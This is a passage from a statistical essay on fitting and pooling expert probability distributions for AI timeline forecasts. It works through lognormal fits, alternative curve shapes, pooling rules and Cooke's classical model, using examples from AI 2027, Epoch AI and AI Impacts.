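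The most extreme interval in the forecast is for the time horizon an AI would need to do all of a leading company's coding. Lifland put it at 10 years of human work on an extended version of METR's tasks, with an 80% interval from 1 month to 1,200 years. The fitted lognormal has a σ of 3.74 and a mean of about 10,700 years. Its mode is about one minute, even though the best public model could already do 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability.

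Neither figure should be taken as Lifland's belief. They barely distort his forecast, because it counts how many times the time horizon must double from 15 minutes. Ten years of work is about 16 doublings away, and the interval runs from 9 to 23 doublings. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, even an enormous requirement adds only a few more doublings. The distortion would be much larger in a model that multiplied costs by the required horizon, because a few draws in the tens of thousands of years would dominate its average.

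### Keeping the expert's median

The simplest way to respect a stated median is to drop one of the bounds. Analytica's *Log-normal distribution*, a page of documentation for modelling software, gives the formula for fitting a lognormal to a median and a 95th percentile. The same method works with a 90th or a 10th, but FutureSearch's three numbers for feedback show what it costs:

| Numbers used | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Mean |
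|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bounds | 1.7 | 9.9 | 58 | 26 |
| Median and upper bound | 5.8 | 18.3 | 58 | 27 |
| Median and lower bound | 1.7 | 18.3 | 197 | 102 |

Each row conflicts with one of the forecasters' answers, and the last does so absurdly. A three-point fit uses a more flexible curve, so there is no need to choose which answer to contradict.

One option is to join two half-lognormals at the median. The lower half has a σ of ln(18.3/1.7)/1.2816, or 1.85, and the upper half has a σ of ln(58/18.3)/1.2816, or 0.90. Half of the draws come from each side. The joined curve matches all three numbers and never goes below zero, but its height jumps at the median, which no expert intended.

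Another is to shift the lognormal sideways. Instead of fitting the quantity itself, the modeller fits its distance from a starting point c, and the three numbers determine where that point must be:

c = (ab − m²) / (a + b − 2m)

Here m is the stated median. For the feedback gap, c is −10.2 months. The curve is smooth and passes through all three points, but it also gives a 6.6% chance that the gap is negative. Shifting works better when the quantity has a natural minimum. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate how many times faster AI research will go once an AI can do all the coding, and they assume this multiple can't be below 1. They therefore subtract 1 from both bounds before fitting. Lifland's interval of 2.5 to 40 has a median of about 8.6 under this method, close to the 8.5 he reports. With an ordinary lognormal, the median would be 10.

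Truncation means cutting off impossible values and scaling up the rest so that the probabilities still add to 100%. Epoch AI truncates its normal curves for growth in world output and in AI spending at −1% a year. Less than 2% of each curve's probability lies below the cut, so the curves barely change. For a wide interval near zero, truncation can move the percentiles away from the expert's bounds. A normal curve with its 10th and 90th percentiles at 0.5 and 18 months has 8.8% of its probability below zero. Truncating it at zero moves the 10th percentile to 3.0 months, so the modeller has to adjust the curve until the truncated version matches the bounds.

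The metalog distribution was designed for fitting percentiles directly. Its formula gives the value at any percentile p, and the modeller can add terms until the curve reproduces all the expert's answers. The version for a positive quantity with three terms is:

ln(x) = a₁ + a₂L + a₃(p − 0.5)L, with L = ln(p / (1 − p))

FutureSearch's answers on feedback give a₁ = 2.907, a₂ = 0.803 and a₃ = −0.696. If a₃ were zero, the curve would be symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, like a lognormal. The negative a₃ stretches the lower side and compresses the upper side. The middle 50% of the distribution runs from 6.3 to 36.5 months, compared with 3.9 to 25 months for the lognormal fitted to the bounds.

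These fixes require the modeller to have collected a median, but Epoch's model accepted only two numbers for each input. XPT participants had each given five percentiles for the inputs that Hadshar and the institute entered, so the model did not use three of the five.

Fitting a flexible curve to the expert's three numbers doesn't show whether the expert meant what they imply. The only way to check is to show the expert the fitted curve, preferably as statements to accept or reject. For K-performance, Epoch's lognormal implies a 1% chance that fewer than about 290 tokens would be enough and a 1% chance that more than 1.5 million would be needed, the length of some 270 papers. A respondent who had only thought about the range from 2,000 to 222,000 might find one of these claims ridiculous. FutureSearch's forecasters would presumably have rejected a curve that gave a two-thirds chance of a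 gap below their own median.

### Reasons to choose a lognormal

Many inputs to AI forecasts can't be negative, and a lognormal never produces a negative draw. It also fits how people tend to reason about vague quantities. Someone who estimates 20,000 tokens, but thinks the estimate might be wrong by a factor of ten, has described a range from 2,000 to 200,000, which is symmetrical on a log scale.

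A lognormal also arises when a quantity is the product of many independent factors, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and sums of many independent parts tend towards a normal distribution. The product of independent lognormals is itself lognormal, even with only two or three factors. Its median is the product of their medians, and its σ² is the sum of their σ² values.

Lifland's estimate for the feedback gap uses this property, although he doesn't write it out. He first guessed that taking away automatic scoring would set AI systems back by 1 to 18 months. He thought this covered 5% to 50% of the way to tasks that are truly hard to evaluate, so the full gap would be 2 to 20 times as large. (The forecast has "2 to 10", which must be a slip, since 5% goes into 100% twenty times.) Finally, he expected earlier progress to have closed most of that gap, with 10% to 50% left. Multiplying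 the three medians gives:

√(1 × 18) × √(2 × 20) × √(0.1 × 0.5) = 6.0 months

If the three ranges are independent 80% intervals, their product has an 80% interval of 0.8 to 45 months. Lifland used this same interval, which he says he got by asking o3-mini, an OpenAI model. Multiplying the low ends and the high ends separately would have given 0.2 to 180 months. That is much too wide, because three independent guesses are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction.

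The same rule reproduces a result of Epoch's model without a simulation. K-performance has a σ of 1.84 and the slowdown factor has a σ of 1.63, so their ratio has a σ of 2.46. Raising the ratio to the power of 6.5 multiplies its σ by 6.5, so the 80% interval for computing is about 18 orders of magnitude wide.

Lifland's second step also relied on the fact that the reciprocal of a lognormal quantity is lognormal. This matters for growth, which forecasters describe as either a rate or a doubling time. Lifland and Jurkovic give an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months for the doubling time of AI systems' time horizons, which is equivalent to 1.33 to 4.8 doublings a year. A lognormal fitted to either interval has the same median, 4.7 months or 2.5 doublings a year. A normal curve fitted to the months is centred on 5.75 months, but one fitted to the yearly rates is centred on 3.07 doublings a year,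 or one every 3.9 months. With a normal curve, the forecast would therefore depend on a choice of unit that has nothing to do with the expert's beliefs.

Vivarium Research's *Statistics Distributions of Uncertainty*, a guide for health modellers, suggests checking whether a lognormal suits a published estimate by comparing the central value with √(ab), the geometric mean of the interval's endpoints. By this test, a lognormal suits Epoch's slowdown factor, which has a stated median of 53.1 and a geometric mean of 53.4. It also roughly suits the historical estimate of algorithmic progress in computer vision, which has a central value of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year and a geometric mean of 0.43. For that input, a lognormal would have kept the model closer to the historical study than Epoch's normal curve did.

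### Where those reasons fail

The argument that multiplying many independent factors produces a lognormal distribution applies better to quantities in the world, such as incomes, than to opinions. An expert who estimates K-performance by adjusting up or down from the length of a scientific paper isn't multiplying many independent factors. A lognormal may still summarize that guess conveniently, but the argument gives no special reason to trust the distribution's tails.

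Some quantities also have an upper limit. Epoch uses a lognormal with a median of 0.14% for the largest share of world output that anyone would spend on one training run. The share exceeds 100% in about one draw in 6,500, which is too rare to affect the forecast. But a lognormal would be a bad choice for a share centred on 50%.

A lognormal can't assign any probability to an answer of zero or to an event never happening. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI able to handle large codebases could already manage several projects at once, making the gap between the two abilities zero. A lognormal spreads that 20% over small positive values. It is better to ask for the 20% separately and fit a curve to the rest. Two distinct possibilities, such as a gap of one month or one of five years, also need separate treatment, because a lognormal puts its median between them, where the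 expert thinks the answer is unlikely to be.

Dates cause another problem, because a lognormal needs a zero point and the calendar has no natural one. Lifland gave a lognormal with an 80% interval from September 2025 to January 2031 for the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of research tasks. Counted from April 2025, when the forecast appeared, the bounds are 5 and 69 months away and the median is October 2026. Counted from January 2025, they are 8 and 72 months away and the median is January 2027. titotal noticed that the code seemed to start each simulation on the day someone ran it, and worried that the answer would change from day to day. If the code measures this interval from the same moving start, running it in June 2025 would move the median to August 2026 without any new evidence.

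Forecasters disagree about whether the lognormal's tails are too fat or too thin. A mean of 10,700 years suggests that the upper tail is far too heavy. But Lifland wanted "an even fatter right tail than a lognormal" for the time horizon that real coding work would require, which he put at 6 months with an 80% interval from 1 week to 12 years. Two percentiles aren't enough to resolve the disagreement, because distributions with the same 90th percentile can have very different tails beyond it.

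### Doubling times and very fast growth

In an online discussion of the *AI 2027* forecast, a critic argued that a lognormal is the wrong distribution for doubling times because it gives far too much probability to extremely short ones, and so makes very early dates look too likely. The critic proposed using an inverse Gaussian distribution with the same mean and variance instead.

The inverse Gaussian describes how long a randomly fluctuating quantity with a steady upward drift takes to reach a fixed level. According to Marshall and Olkin (2007), Schrödinger and Smoluchowski both derived it in 1915 from the motion of a drifting particle. An investment has doubled when the logarithm of its value has risen by ln 2. Buchen, Partington and colleagues (2017) show that if this logarithm drifts upwards and returns are normally distributed, the doubling time has an inverse Gaussian distribution.

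The formula for its density, in the form Tweedie uses, is:

f(x) = √(λ / (2πx³)) × exp(−λ(x − μ)² / (2μ²x))

μ is the mean, and λ measures precision, with a variance of μ³/λ. As x approaches zero, the exponential term shrinks extremely fast, faster than anything in the lognormal. So the critic is right about the far end of the tail. How much it matters depends on the interval.

Lifland and Jurkovic use two intervals for doubling times. The first, 2.5 to 9 months, describes the trend in early 2025. The lognormal for this interval has a mean of 5.37 months, and the matching inverse Gaussian has a λ of 18.9. The chance of a doubling time under two months is 4.2% with the lognormal and 4.1% with the inverse Gaussian. The chance of one under one month is about three times as high with the lognormal (0.09%) as with the inverse Gaussian (0.03%), but both chances are too small to affect a forecast.

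The second interval, 0.5 to 18 months, applies once AI systems have mastered RE-Bench. Its lognormal has a median of 3 months and a mean of 7.97, and the matching λ is 1.32. The last column of the table gives a third option, a normal distribution for the growth rate with equivalent bounds of 0.67 to 24 doublings a year.

| Chance that the doubling time is below | Lognormal | Inverse Gaussian | Normal growth rate |
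|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 months (3 days) | 0.75% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |
| 0.25 months | 3.8% | 2.6% | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 months | 10% | 12% | 10% |
| 1 month | 22% | 29% | 51% |
| 3 months | 50% | 59% | 82% |

The objection holds only for doubling times below about 11 days. Above that, the inverse Gaussian makes fast growth more likely. Its median is 2.1 months instead of 3, so switching to it would make the typical forecast earlier. Using a normal distribution for the growth rate would make the forecast much earlier still, with a median doubling time of about one month, but would also give a 9% chance that growth is zero or negative and no doubling ever occurs.

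The extra probability below 11 days has little effect on the date. At the median values of Lifland's inputs, the time horizon has to double about five times after that point to reach the next milestone. Those doublings take half a month in total at 3 days each, or two and a half months at half a month each. In both cases, the other gaps account for most of the remaining wait.

The derivation of the inverse Gaussian is also a problem because it assumes random fluctuations around a known drift, as with an investment whose long-run return is established. Lifland and Jurkovic were mostly unsure about the trend itself. The derivation doesn't apply when someone expects the doubling time to stay fairly steady but doesn't know whether it is 3 months or 6.

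The second interval looks odd in the drifting model, where average growth comes partly from the drift and partly from the fluctuations, because upward swings compound. To match that interval, 0.5 to 18 months, about two thirds of the growth would have to come from fluctuations, compared with 9% for the first interval, 2.5 to 9 months. The critic concluded that the width of the range was driving the early dates. The lognormal shows a similar effect. Moving from the first interval to the second lowers the median doubling time from 4.7 months to 3 but raises the mean from 5.4 to 8. Lifland and Jurkovic wanted a faster central estimate and more uncertainty, so part of the shift was deliberate. But a reader who doubts the half-month lower bound should challenge that number directly, since a different curve through the same bounds would keep it.

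### Four shapes for one interval

The interval of 0.5 to 18 months is also Lifland's estimate for the gap in handling large codebases, and we can use it to compare the lognormal with three common alternatives. One is the gamma distribution, which stays positive like the lognormal but has a thinner upper tail. Cook shows how to fit it. The ratio between two percentiles depends only on the shape parameter, so a computer searches for the shape that gives the required ratio, here 18/0.5 = 36, and then sets the scale to match the interval. This gives a shape of about 0.81 and a scale of 9.2 months.

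A triangular distribution rises in a straight line to a peak, then falls in a straight line to zero at its maximum value. All four curves have the same 10th and 90th percentiles, but the triangular distribution needs a third number, so the table puts its peak at Lifland's central estimate of 3 months.

| Shape | Median (months) | Mean | 99th percentile | Chance below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 3.0 | 8.0 | 78 | 0 |
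| Gamma | 4.7 | 7.4 | 38 | 0 |
| Triangular | 7.5 | 8.4 | 24 | 8% |
| Normal | 9.3 | 9.3 | 25 | 9% |

The means differ by no more than a quarter, but the largest median is three times the smallest. The choice of shape therefore matters more to a forecaster who reports a median date than to one who needs only an average cost. The lognormal also gives a 1% chance of a gap of six years or more, while the triangular distribution has a maximum of 26.5 months.

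Modellers often treat an expert's two bounds as the lowest and highest possible values of a triangular distribution. With a minimum of 0.5 months, a peak at 3 and a maximum of 18, the 80% interval narrows to between 2.6 and 12.9 months. If the expert gave 0.5 to 18 months as an 80% interval, the triangular distribution removes the 20% chance they had left for values outside it.

Asking the expert for a median would usually be enough to choose between these curves. An answer of 3 months is close to the lognormal, and an answer of 5 fits the gamma better. If the answer is 9, a normal curve fits the middle, but the modeller still has to ask what the expert thinks about values below zero. If rare large values of the input could dominate the result, it is worth also asking about the 99th percentile, since 25 months and 78 months differ enough that most experts would favour one.

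## Combining the answers of a few experts

After fitting a curve to each expert's answers, a modeller must merge the curves, because the simulation draws each input from a single distribution. Several rules do this, and their results can differ widely. With two experts whose estimates differ by a factor of 10, one rule gives an 80% interval spanning a factor of 10, and another gives one spanning a factor of 45.

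### Four pooling rules

Let Fᵢ(x) be the probability that expert i gives to a true value below x, and let Qᵢ(p) be the value that the same expert gives for percentile p. The linear pool averages the probabilities:

F(x) = (F₁(x) + … + Fₙ(x)) / n

To draw from it, a simulation picks one expert at random in each run and then draws from that expert's curve.

Quantile averaging averages the values that the experts give for the same percentile:

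Q(p) = (Q₁(p) + … + Qₙ(p)) / n

In each run, the simulation draws one percentile, takes every expert's value at that percentile, and averages them. For quantities that span several factors of ten, it makes more sense to average the logarithms of these values, which amounts to taking their geometric mean.

The median of experts takes the middle one of the probabilities F₁(x) to Fₙ(x) at every x. The last rule works with odds, which are a probability divided by its complement, so that 20% becomes 0.25. If Oᵢ(x) stands for the odds Fᵢ(x) / (1 − Fᵢ(x)), the geometric mean of odds is:

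O(x) = (O₁(x) × … × Oₙ(x))^(1/n)

The pooled probability is then O(x) / (1 + O(x)).

Suppose one expert gives an 80% interval of 1 to 10 for some input, and another gives 10 to 100. If both distributions are lognormal, their medians are about 3.2 and 32.

| Rule | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 1.5 | 10 | 67 |
| Quantile averaging, on logarithms | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
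| Quantile averaging, on the values themselves | 5.5 | 17 | 55 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.8 | 10 | 27 |

The table has no row for the median of experts because there is no middle answer when there are only two experts. Modellers usually take the midpoint instead, which gives the same result as the linear pool if they work with probabilities and as quantile averaging if they work with values.

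The linear pool is wider because it counts disagreement as uncertainty. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, gives its variance as the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their means. Measured in factors of ten, the example has 0.15 from the experts' own doubts and 0.25 from the gap between them. Quantile averaging on logarithms keeps only the 0.15. As *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022) notes, the linear pool and quantile averaging have the same mean, but quantile averaging never has the larger variance. (Both have to use the same scale for this to hold.)

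If the forecasters averaged their colleagues' percentiles in Epoch AI's staff poll on K-performance, disagreement about the median had little or no effect on the width of the published interval. The width would then reflect how unsure a typical colleague was, and a linear pool of the same answers would have given a wider interval.

### When each answer is right

The linear pool suits experts who hold rival theories. One expert might think that a transformative AI only has to sustain a single scientific paper, and the other that it has to sustain a whole research programme. The true value is then probably close to one of their estimates, not midway between them. In the example, the linear pool gives only a 28.5% chance that the true value is within a factor of two of 10. Quantile averaging on logarithms gives 56%, although neither expert would call 10 a good guess.

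Quantile averaging suits experts who understand the question in the same way but have seen different evidence. Their errors partly cancel, so the middle is a better guess than either end. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows that a linear pool of experts who each express the right amount of doubt is too wide. If the two experts' errors were also independent, even quantile averaging would be too cautious. Treating their answers as two measurements of the same thing gives an interval of 4.4 to 23.

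But two well-calibrated experts with independent errors and intervals this wide would give medians a factor of ten or more apart only about 7% of the time. A gap like that suggests that at least one of them is too confident, and a linear pool partly corrects for overconfidence by widening the result. The linear pool is therefore the safer default for a few AI forecasters who disagree by a factor of ten. It can't help when overconfident forecasters agree, because there is then no disagreement to widen the result. This can easily happen with colleagues who have read the same papers.

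The argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it responds more to extreme probabilities than the linear pool does. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) notes that averaging 1% and 10% gives 5.5%, while averaging 0.1% and 10% gives 5.05%, so the linear pool barely changes when one forecaster's probability falls tenfold. The geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this as taking experts seriously when they assign low probabilities. This helps if the forecaster who answers 0.1% knows something, but does harm if the forecaster is merely overconfident. An answer of exactly 0% makes the pooled probability zero, regardless of the other answers.

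### The spread of medians

Modellers sometimes ask several people for a best guess and use the range of the replies as the interval for the input. That range measures disagreement, which can be small even when everyone is very unsure. For example, ten colleagues might all give medians between 9 and 11, each with an 80% interval of about 1 to 100. If the modeller enters 9 to 11, each colleague would think that interval about 4% likely to contain the true value.

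*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked three groups for the longest time horizon, at 80% reliability, that an AI would reach by the end of the year. The median was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. This agreement to within half an hour is weaker evidence than it may seem. The best system at the start of the survey had a horizon of 1.5 hours, and the medians don't show how likely anyone thought 2 hours or 8 hours was.

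Readers of large surveys can make a related mistake by taking the uncertainty in the average for the spread of opinion. AI Impacts' published charts for its survey of AI researchers had a 95% band around the average curve, which showed how much that average might shift with a different sample of respondents. The band narrows as more people answer, even if they disagree as much as ever. Adamczewski found that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

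### AI Impacts' survey, pooled again

In a paper for AI Impacts, Adamczewski re-analyzed the organization's 2023 survey. Each respondent had supplied three points, each pairing a date with a probability. Grace and colleagues had fitted a gamma distribution to each person's points and then averaged the probabilities for each year, which makes their result a linear pool.

A gamma distribution, like a lognormal, generally can't pass through three given points. Grace and colleagues chose the curve that minimised a loss function, the squared error in the probabilities, which treats a miss of five percentage points as equally bad at 50% and at 99%. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. Adamczewski judges that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. He tried a logarithmic loss, which penalises errors near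 0% and 100% much more heavily. He also tried a family of flexible curves that pass through all three points.

Neither change made much difference to the pooled dates. Adamczewski says he doesn't fully understand why, but most of the original fits were acceptable, and an error of ten points in one person's curve barely changes an average over hundreds. In a poll of four, the same error would move the pooled probability by 2.5 points.

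The pooling rule mattered more, and several rules failed. For the years until machines could do every occupation with 50% probability, the median reply was 70, but a few enormous answers raised the mean to 784,000, so averaging the years was ruled out. The geometric mean of odds failed because many respondents had answered 0% or 100%. Adamczewski got it to work by replacing probabilities beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself, but the result then depended on that choice. With limits of about 10% and 90%, it roughly matched the linear pool.

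The remaining options were the linear pool and the median of experts. Adamczewski chose the median. He also merged the answers about tasks with those about occupations, weighting the two sets equally.

| Version | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, earlier method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, earlier method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged, new method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

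(Grace and colleagues published 2116 for the 50% date for occupations, a little later than in this reconstruction.) The move to 2073 comes mostly from merging the two questions, since Adamczewski's method gives nearly the same 50% dates as theirs when he keeps the questions apart. Averaging two curves can't explain the 80% date of 2103, which is earlier than both of the originals. Since the choice of fitted curve hardly mattered, that date must come from using the median. In every case he plotted, the median gave later dates than the linear pool for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones.

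A narrower result isn't necessarily better. On occupations, one large group of respondents gave probabilities near zero for 2080 and 2100, and another gave probabilities near one. The median is fragile when answers are this polarised. If five experts answer 2%, 3%, 5%, 95% and 98%, the median is 5% and the mean is 41%. If the third expert answers 90% instead, the median rises to 90%, but the mean only to 58%. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it for convenience, because taking the middle probability in each year gives the same curve as taking the middle year for each probability.

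He is much more confident in his advice on presentation. He wants charts to show the range of individual answers, and summaries to give two dates, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, instead of a single median year. The middle half of respondents put the chance by 2048 between 1% and 60%, and a single date would not show that range.

Adamczewski argues for merging the two questions because readers pick one anyway. Of seven papers he found that cited either date, six gave only the earlier one, which came from the question about tasks. The drawback is that the merged date, 2073, is the date for a question nobody was asked, and it hides how strongly the wording affected the replies. Adamczewski points out that Grace and colleagues had already merged two question formats that also gave very different dates, so they can't object to merging in principle. Publishing the merged date alongside the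 separate ones would address both concerns.

### Epoch's two rules for published forecasts

In its review of AI timelines, Epoch AI deliberately used two rules to pool ten published forecasts. Five came from explicit models, including Ajeya Cotra's comparison with biological quantities and Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors", which extrapolates from how long researchers have tried without success. The other five were overall judgements from sources such as the forecasting site Metaculus and the successful forecasting team Samotsvety. Eight staff members weighted the forecasts by how much they trusted each one.

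| | Rule | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models | Weighted linear pool | 2032 | 2089 | 3022 |
| Five judgements | Weighted geometric mean of odds | 2025 | 2045 | 2107 |

Epoch reasons that each model starts from its own assumptions, so the overall probability is a linear pool, the sum of each model's probability times the chance that its assumptions hold. People who give an overall judgement have already weighed the competing models, so Epoch treats their answers as information to combine.

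The argument for the linear pool holds only if exactly one of the five models is right. Epoch scaled the weights to add up to 100%, so the combined forecast would not reflect the doubt of any staff member who thought that all five were probably wrong. The judgements also overlap more than the geometric mean of odds suggests. Cotra's personal forecast is one of the five, and Samotsvety's members were chosen partly for their results on Metaculus.

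Epoch warns that the pooled model dates depend heavily on the staff's weights and even more on the pooling rule. A rough check using Epoch's published probabilities for each forecast suggests that the rule isn't the main reason for the 44-year gap between the models' date of 2089 and the judgements' date of 2045. The judgements give a 57% chance by 2050 under both the linear pool and the geometric mean of odds. Their five medians fall between 2039 and 2060, close enough for any sensible rule to give much the same answer. The models give 29% by 2050 with the linear pool and 24% with the geometric mean of odds, and about 51% by 2100 with both. The rule probably matters most in the models' long tail, where the linear pool puts the 90% date a thousand years from now.

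### Cooke's classical model

All these rules can give some experts more weight than others. Roger Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, sets the weights by testing the experts. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) describes the calculation.

The analyst first collects seed questions, which are questions from the experts' own field whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. In 45 published studies, the number of seed questions ranged from 7 to 21, with a median of 10. Each expert usually gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for every question. These three values divide the possible answers into four bins, which for a well-calibrated expert should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

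The calibration score measures how far the actual shares s₁ to s₄ depart from these expected shares p₁ to p₄. For N questions, the analyst calculates:

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, according to a standard table (the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom). It falls steeply. For 20 questions, with misses split evenly between the two sides, it works out like this:

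| True answers inside the expert's 90% intervals | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 18 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.62 |
| 14 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.006 |

An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide intervals, so the model also has an information score. For each question the analyst sets a range that covers the true answer and everything the experts said, plus 10% on each side. If rₖ is the share of that range inside bin k, the information score is the average over all questions of:

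Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

On a range from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores. Suppose the cautious expert, whose information score is 0.23, gave ranges that contained 16 of the 20 true answers, and the precise expert, whose information score is 1.15, gave ranges that contained 12. The products are 0.14 and 0.007, so the cautious expert gets 95% of the weight. Calibration mostly determines the weights because calibration scores can differ by factors of a thousand, while information scores rarely differ by more than a factor of a few.

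The analyst can also exclude everyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off. The usual method is to try different cut-offs and keep the one that gives the pooled distribution the best score on the seed questions. The final answer for the quantity of interest is a linear pool with the resulting weights. In the 45 studies, about 75% of the 453 experts had calibration scores below 0.05, and the optimised weights typically went to one or two people.

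### Does weighting beat a plain average?

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Cooke's weights beat equal weights on the seed questions in 44 of 45 studies. It points out that this comparison favoured Cooke's weights, because the researchers scored the pooled answers with the same formula and questions they had used to set the weights.

A fair test needs questions that were not used to set the weights. The true values of interest usually stay unknown for years, so supporters of the classical model use some seed questions to set the weights and the rest to score the pool. They report that performance weights still do better, by a margin that grows with the number of questions used to set them.

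Sceptics reply that a handful of questions can't measure anyone's calibration. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites several studies in which equal weights did about as well as the alternatives, or only slightly worse. It also cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that an analyst would need 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration. *Forecast combinations* describes a problem well known to other forecasters, the "forecast combination puzzle", in which the simple average repeatedly beats more sophisticated schemes. The most common explanation is that errors in estimating the weights reduce accuracy more than good weights improve it.

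*Chimeric forecasting* (2022) tested performance weights on forecasts of COVID-19 in the United States. The weights made pooled human forecasts of deaths worse with one method of filling in missing forecasts and better with another. The effects were reversed for pooled computer models.

Calleo's simulations suggest that much of the trouble comes from the cut-off. He gave eight artificial experts 20 seed questions and then tested the pools on 40 new ones. Cooke's weights without a cut-off reduced the error score by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. With the optimised cut-off, the score ranged from 6% better to 1% worse. A cut-off that leaves only one or two experts gives up most of the benefit of averaging. The simulations favour weighting in one respect, because the artificial experts are as biased on the new questions as on the seed questions, while real people may be less consistent.

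Calleo's main criticism is that the calibration score treats seed questions as independent when their answers often share a cause. In three studies on political violence, terrorism and oil markets, the 18 to 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although that estimate depends on how he models the dependence. Seed questions about AI would have the same weakness. If an analyst asked for last year's scores on ten benchmarks and progress had been faster than every expert expected, most of the true scores would fall in each expert's top bin, and the calibration score would count that one surprise as many separate failures.

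AI forecasters also lack good seed questions for their hardest inputs. Accurately predicting next quarter's benchmark scores doesn't show that an expert can estimate how long a text an AI must be able to write coherently before it transforms the economy. Equal weights are the sensible choice for a poll of four or five colleagues, since the data needed to choose better weights don't exist.

### Leaving one expert out

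Even with equal weights, each expert on a small panel can change the result a lot. Suppose four experts give lognormal distributions with 80% intervals of 1 to 10, 3 to 30, 10 to 100 and 300 to 3,000. Each cell of the table gives the pooled median, followed by the 80% interval.

| Panel | Linear pool | Quantile averaging, on logarithms | Median of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 18 (2.2 to 1,190) | 31 (9.7 to 97) | 17 (5.5 to 55) |
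| Without 1 to 10 | 37 (5.5 to 1,520) | 66 (21 to 208) | 32 (10 to 100) |
| Without 3 to 30 | 32 (2.0 to 1,520) | 46 (14 to 144) | 32 (10 to 100) |
| Without 10 to 100 | 11 (1.8 to 1,520) | 31 (9.7 to 97) | 9.5 (3 to 30) |
| Without 300 to 3,000 | 9.7 (1.8 to 54) | 9.8 (3.1 to 31) | 9.5 (3 to 30) |

(For all four, the last column takes the geometric mean of the two middle values.)

Removing the expert with the highest estimate would lower the top of the linear pool's interval from 1,190 to 54. The median from quantile averaging would fall by two thirds. In Epoch's Direct Approach, a change of that size in K-performance alters the required computing about 1,700-fold. The median of experts does not depend on how extreme the highest estimate is, but removing any one expert still changes it by nearly a factor of two.

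If the individual answers are still available, a modeller can check in minutes how much the average changes when any one respondent is left out. They are available for the weights that eight members of Epoch's staff gave the five timeline models. Each person's weights, used alone, imply a chance of transformative AI by 2050 of between 16% and 41%. The average is just under 30%, and it stays between 28% and 32% when any one person is left out. If only the third to sixth respondents had answered, the average would have been about the same, but leaving one out could have moved it to 25% or 34%.

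## Combining many judged inputs in AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

The timelines forecast behind *AI 2027* estimates when a company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that does all of the company's AI coding better, faster and more cheaply than its engineers. Lifland and Jurkovic require that the company be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best of those engineers. Nobody has data on such a system, so most of the forecast's inputs are one person's judgement, and each run of the simulation combines more than a dozen such inputs.

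### From a benchmark to a date

Lifland and Jurkovic use two methods. The simpler one extends the trend in AI systems' time horizons until it reaches the length of task they think a superhuman coder must handle. Lifland puts more weight on the other method, called benchmarks and gaps, in which each run goes through these steps:

1. Draw the date when AI matches the best humans on METR's RE-Bench tasks.
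2. Calculate how long AI then needs to reach coding tasks that take people about a month.
3. Draw the sizes of six further gaps in ability, such as handling large codebases, and add them on.
4. Shorten the total, because AI will already be speeding up AI research along the way.
5. Slow progress down from about 2028, when growth in hiring and then in computing becomes hard to sustain.
6. Subtract between a week and six months, because companies have better models internally than the ones they release.

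When titotal reran the code in June 2025 without the fourth step, Lifland's median date came four years later. Lifland expects algorithms to improve 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder exists, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 40, and the simulation raises the speed-up gradually from about 1.1 today. Algorithms count for half of AI progress and computing for the other half, so a calendar month delivers two months of progress when algorithms improve three times as fast and computing grows at its usual pace.

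### Drawing the gaps together

If large codebases are hard for AI, working without outside feedback will probably be hard too. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore draw a value for each gap from normal distributions with a correlation of 0.7, convert each value to a percentile, and use the gap size at that percentile. A run with one unusually large gap then tends to have other large gaps.

Jurkovic gives the codebase gap and the feedback gap the same 80% interval, 0.5 to 18 months, so these two show the effect clearly. The table lists their total in months.

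| Correlation | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 8.5 | 35 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 6.8 | 36 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 36 |

A correlation of 0.7 widens the interval from a factor of 16 to a factor of 28. Nearly all of the widening is at the low end. Without correlation, a very small gap usually comes with a larger one, so a tiny total is rare. At the high end, one enormous gap makes the total enormous whatever the other one does. (Very long delays do become more common, and the standard deviation of the total rises from 28 to 34 months.)

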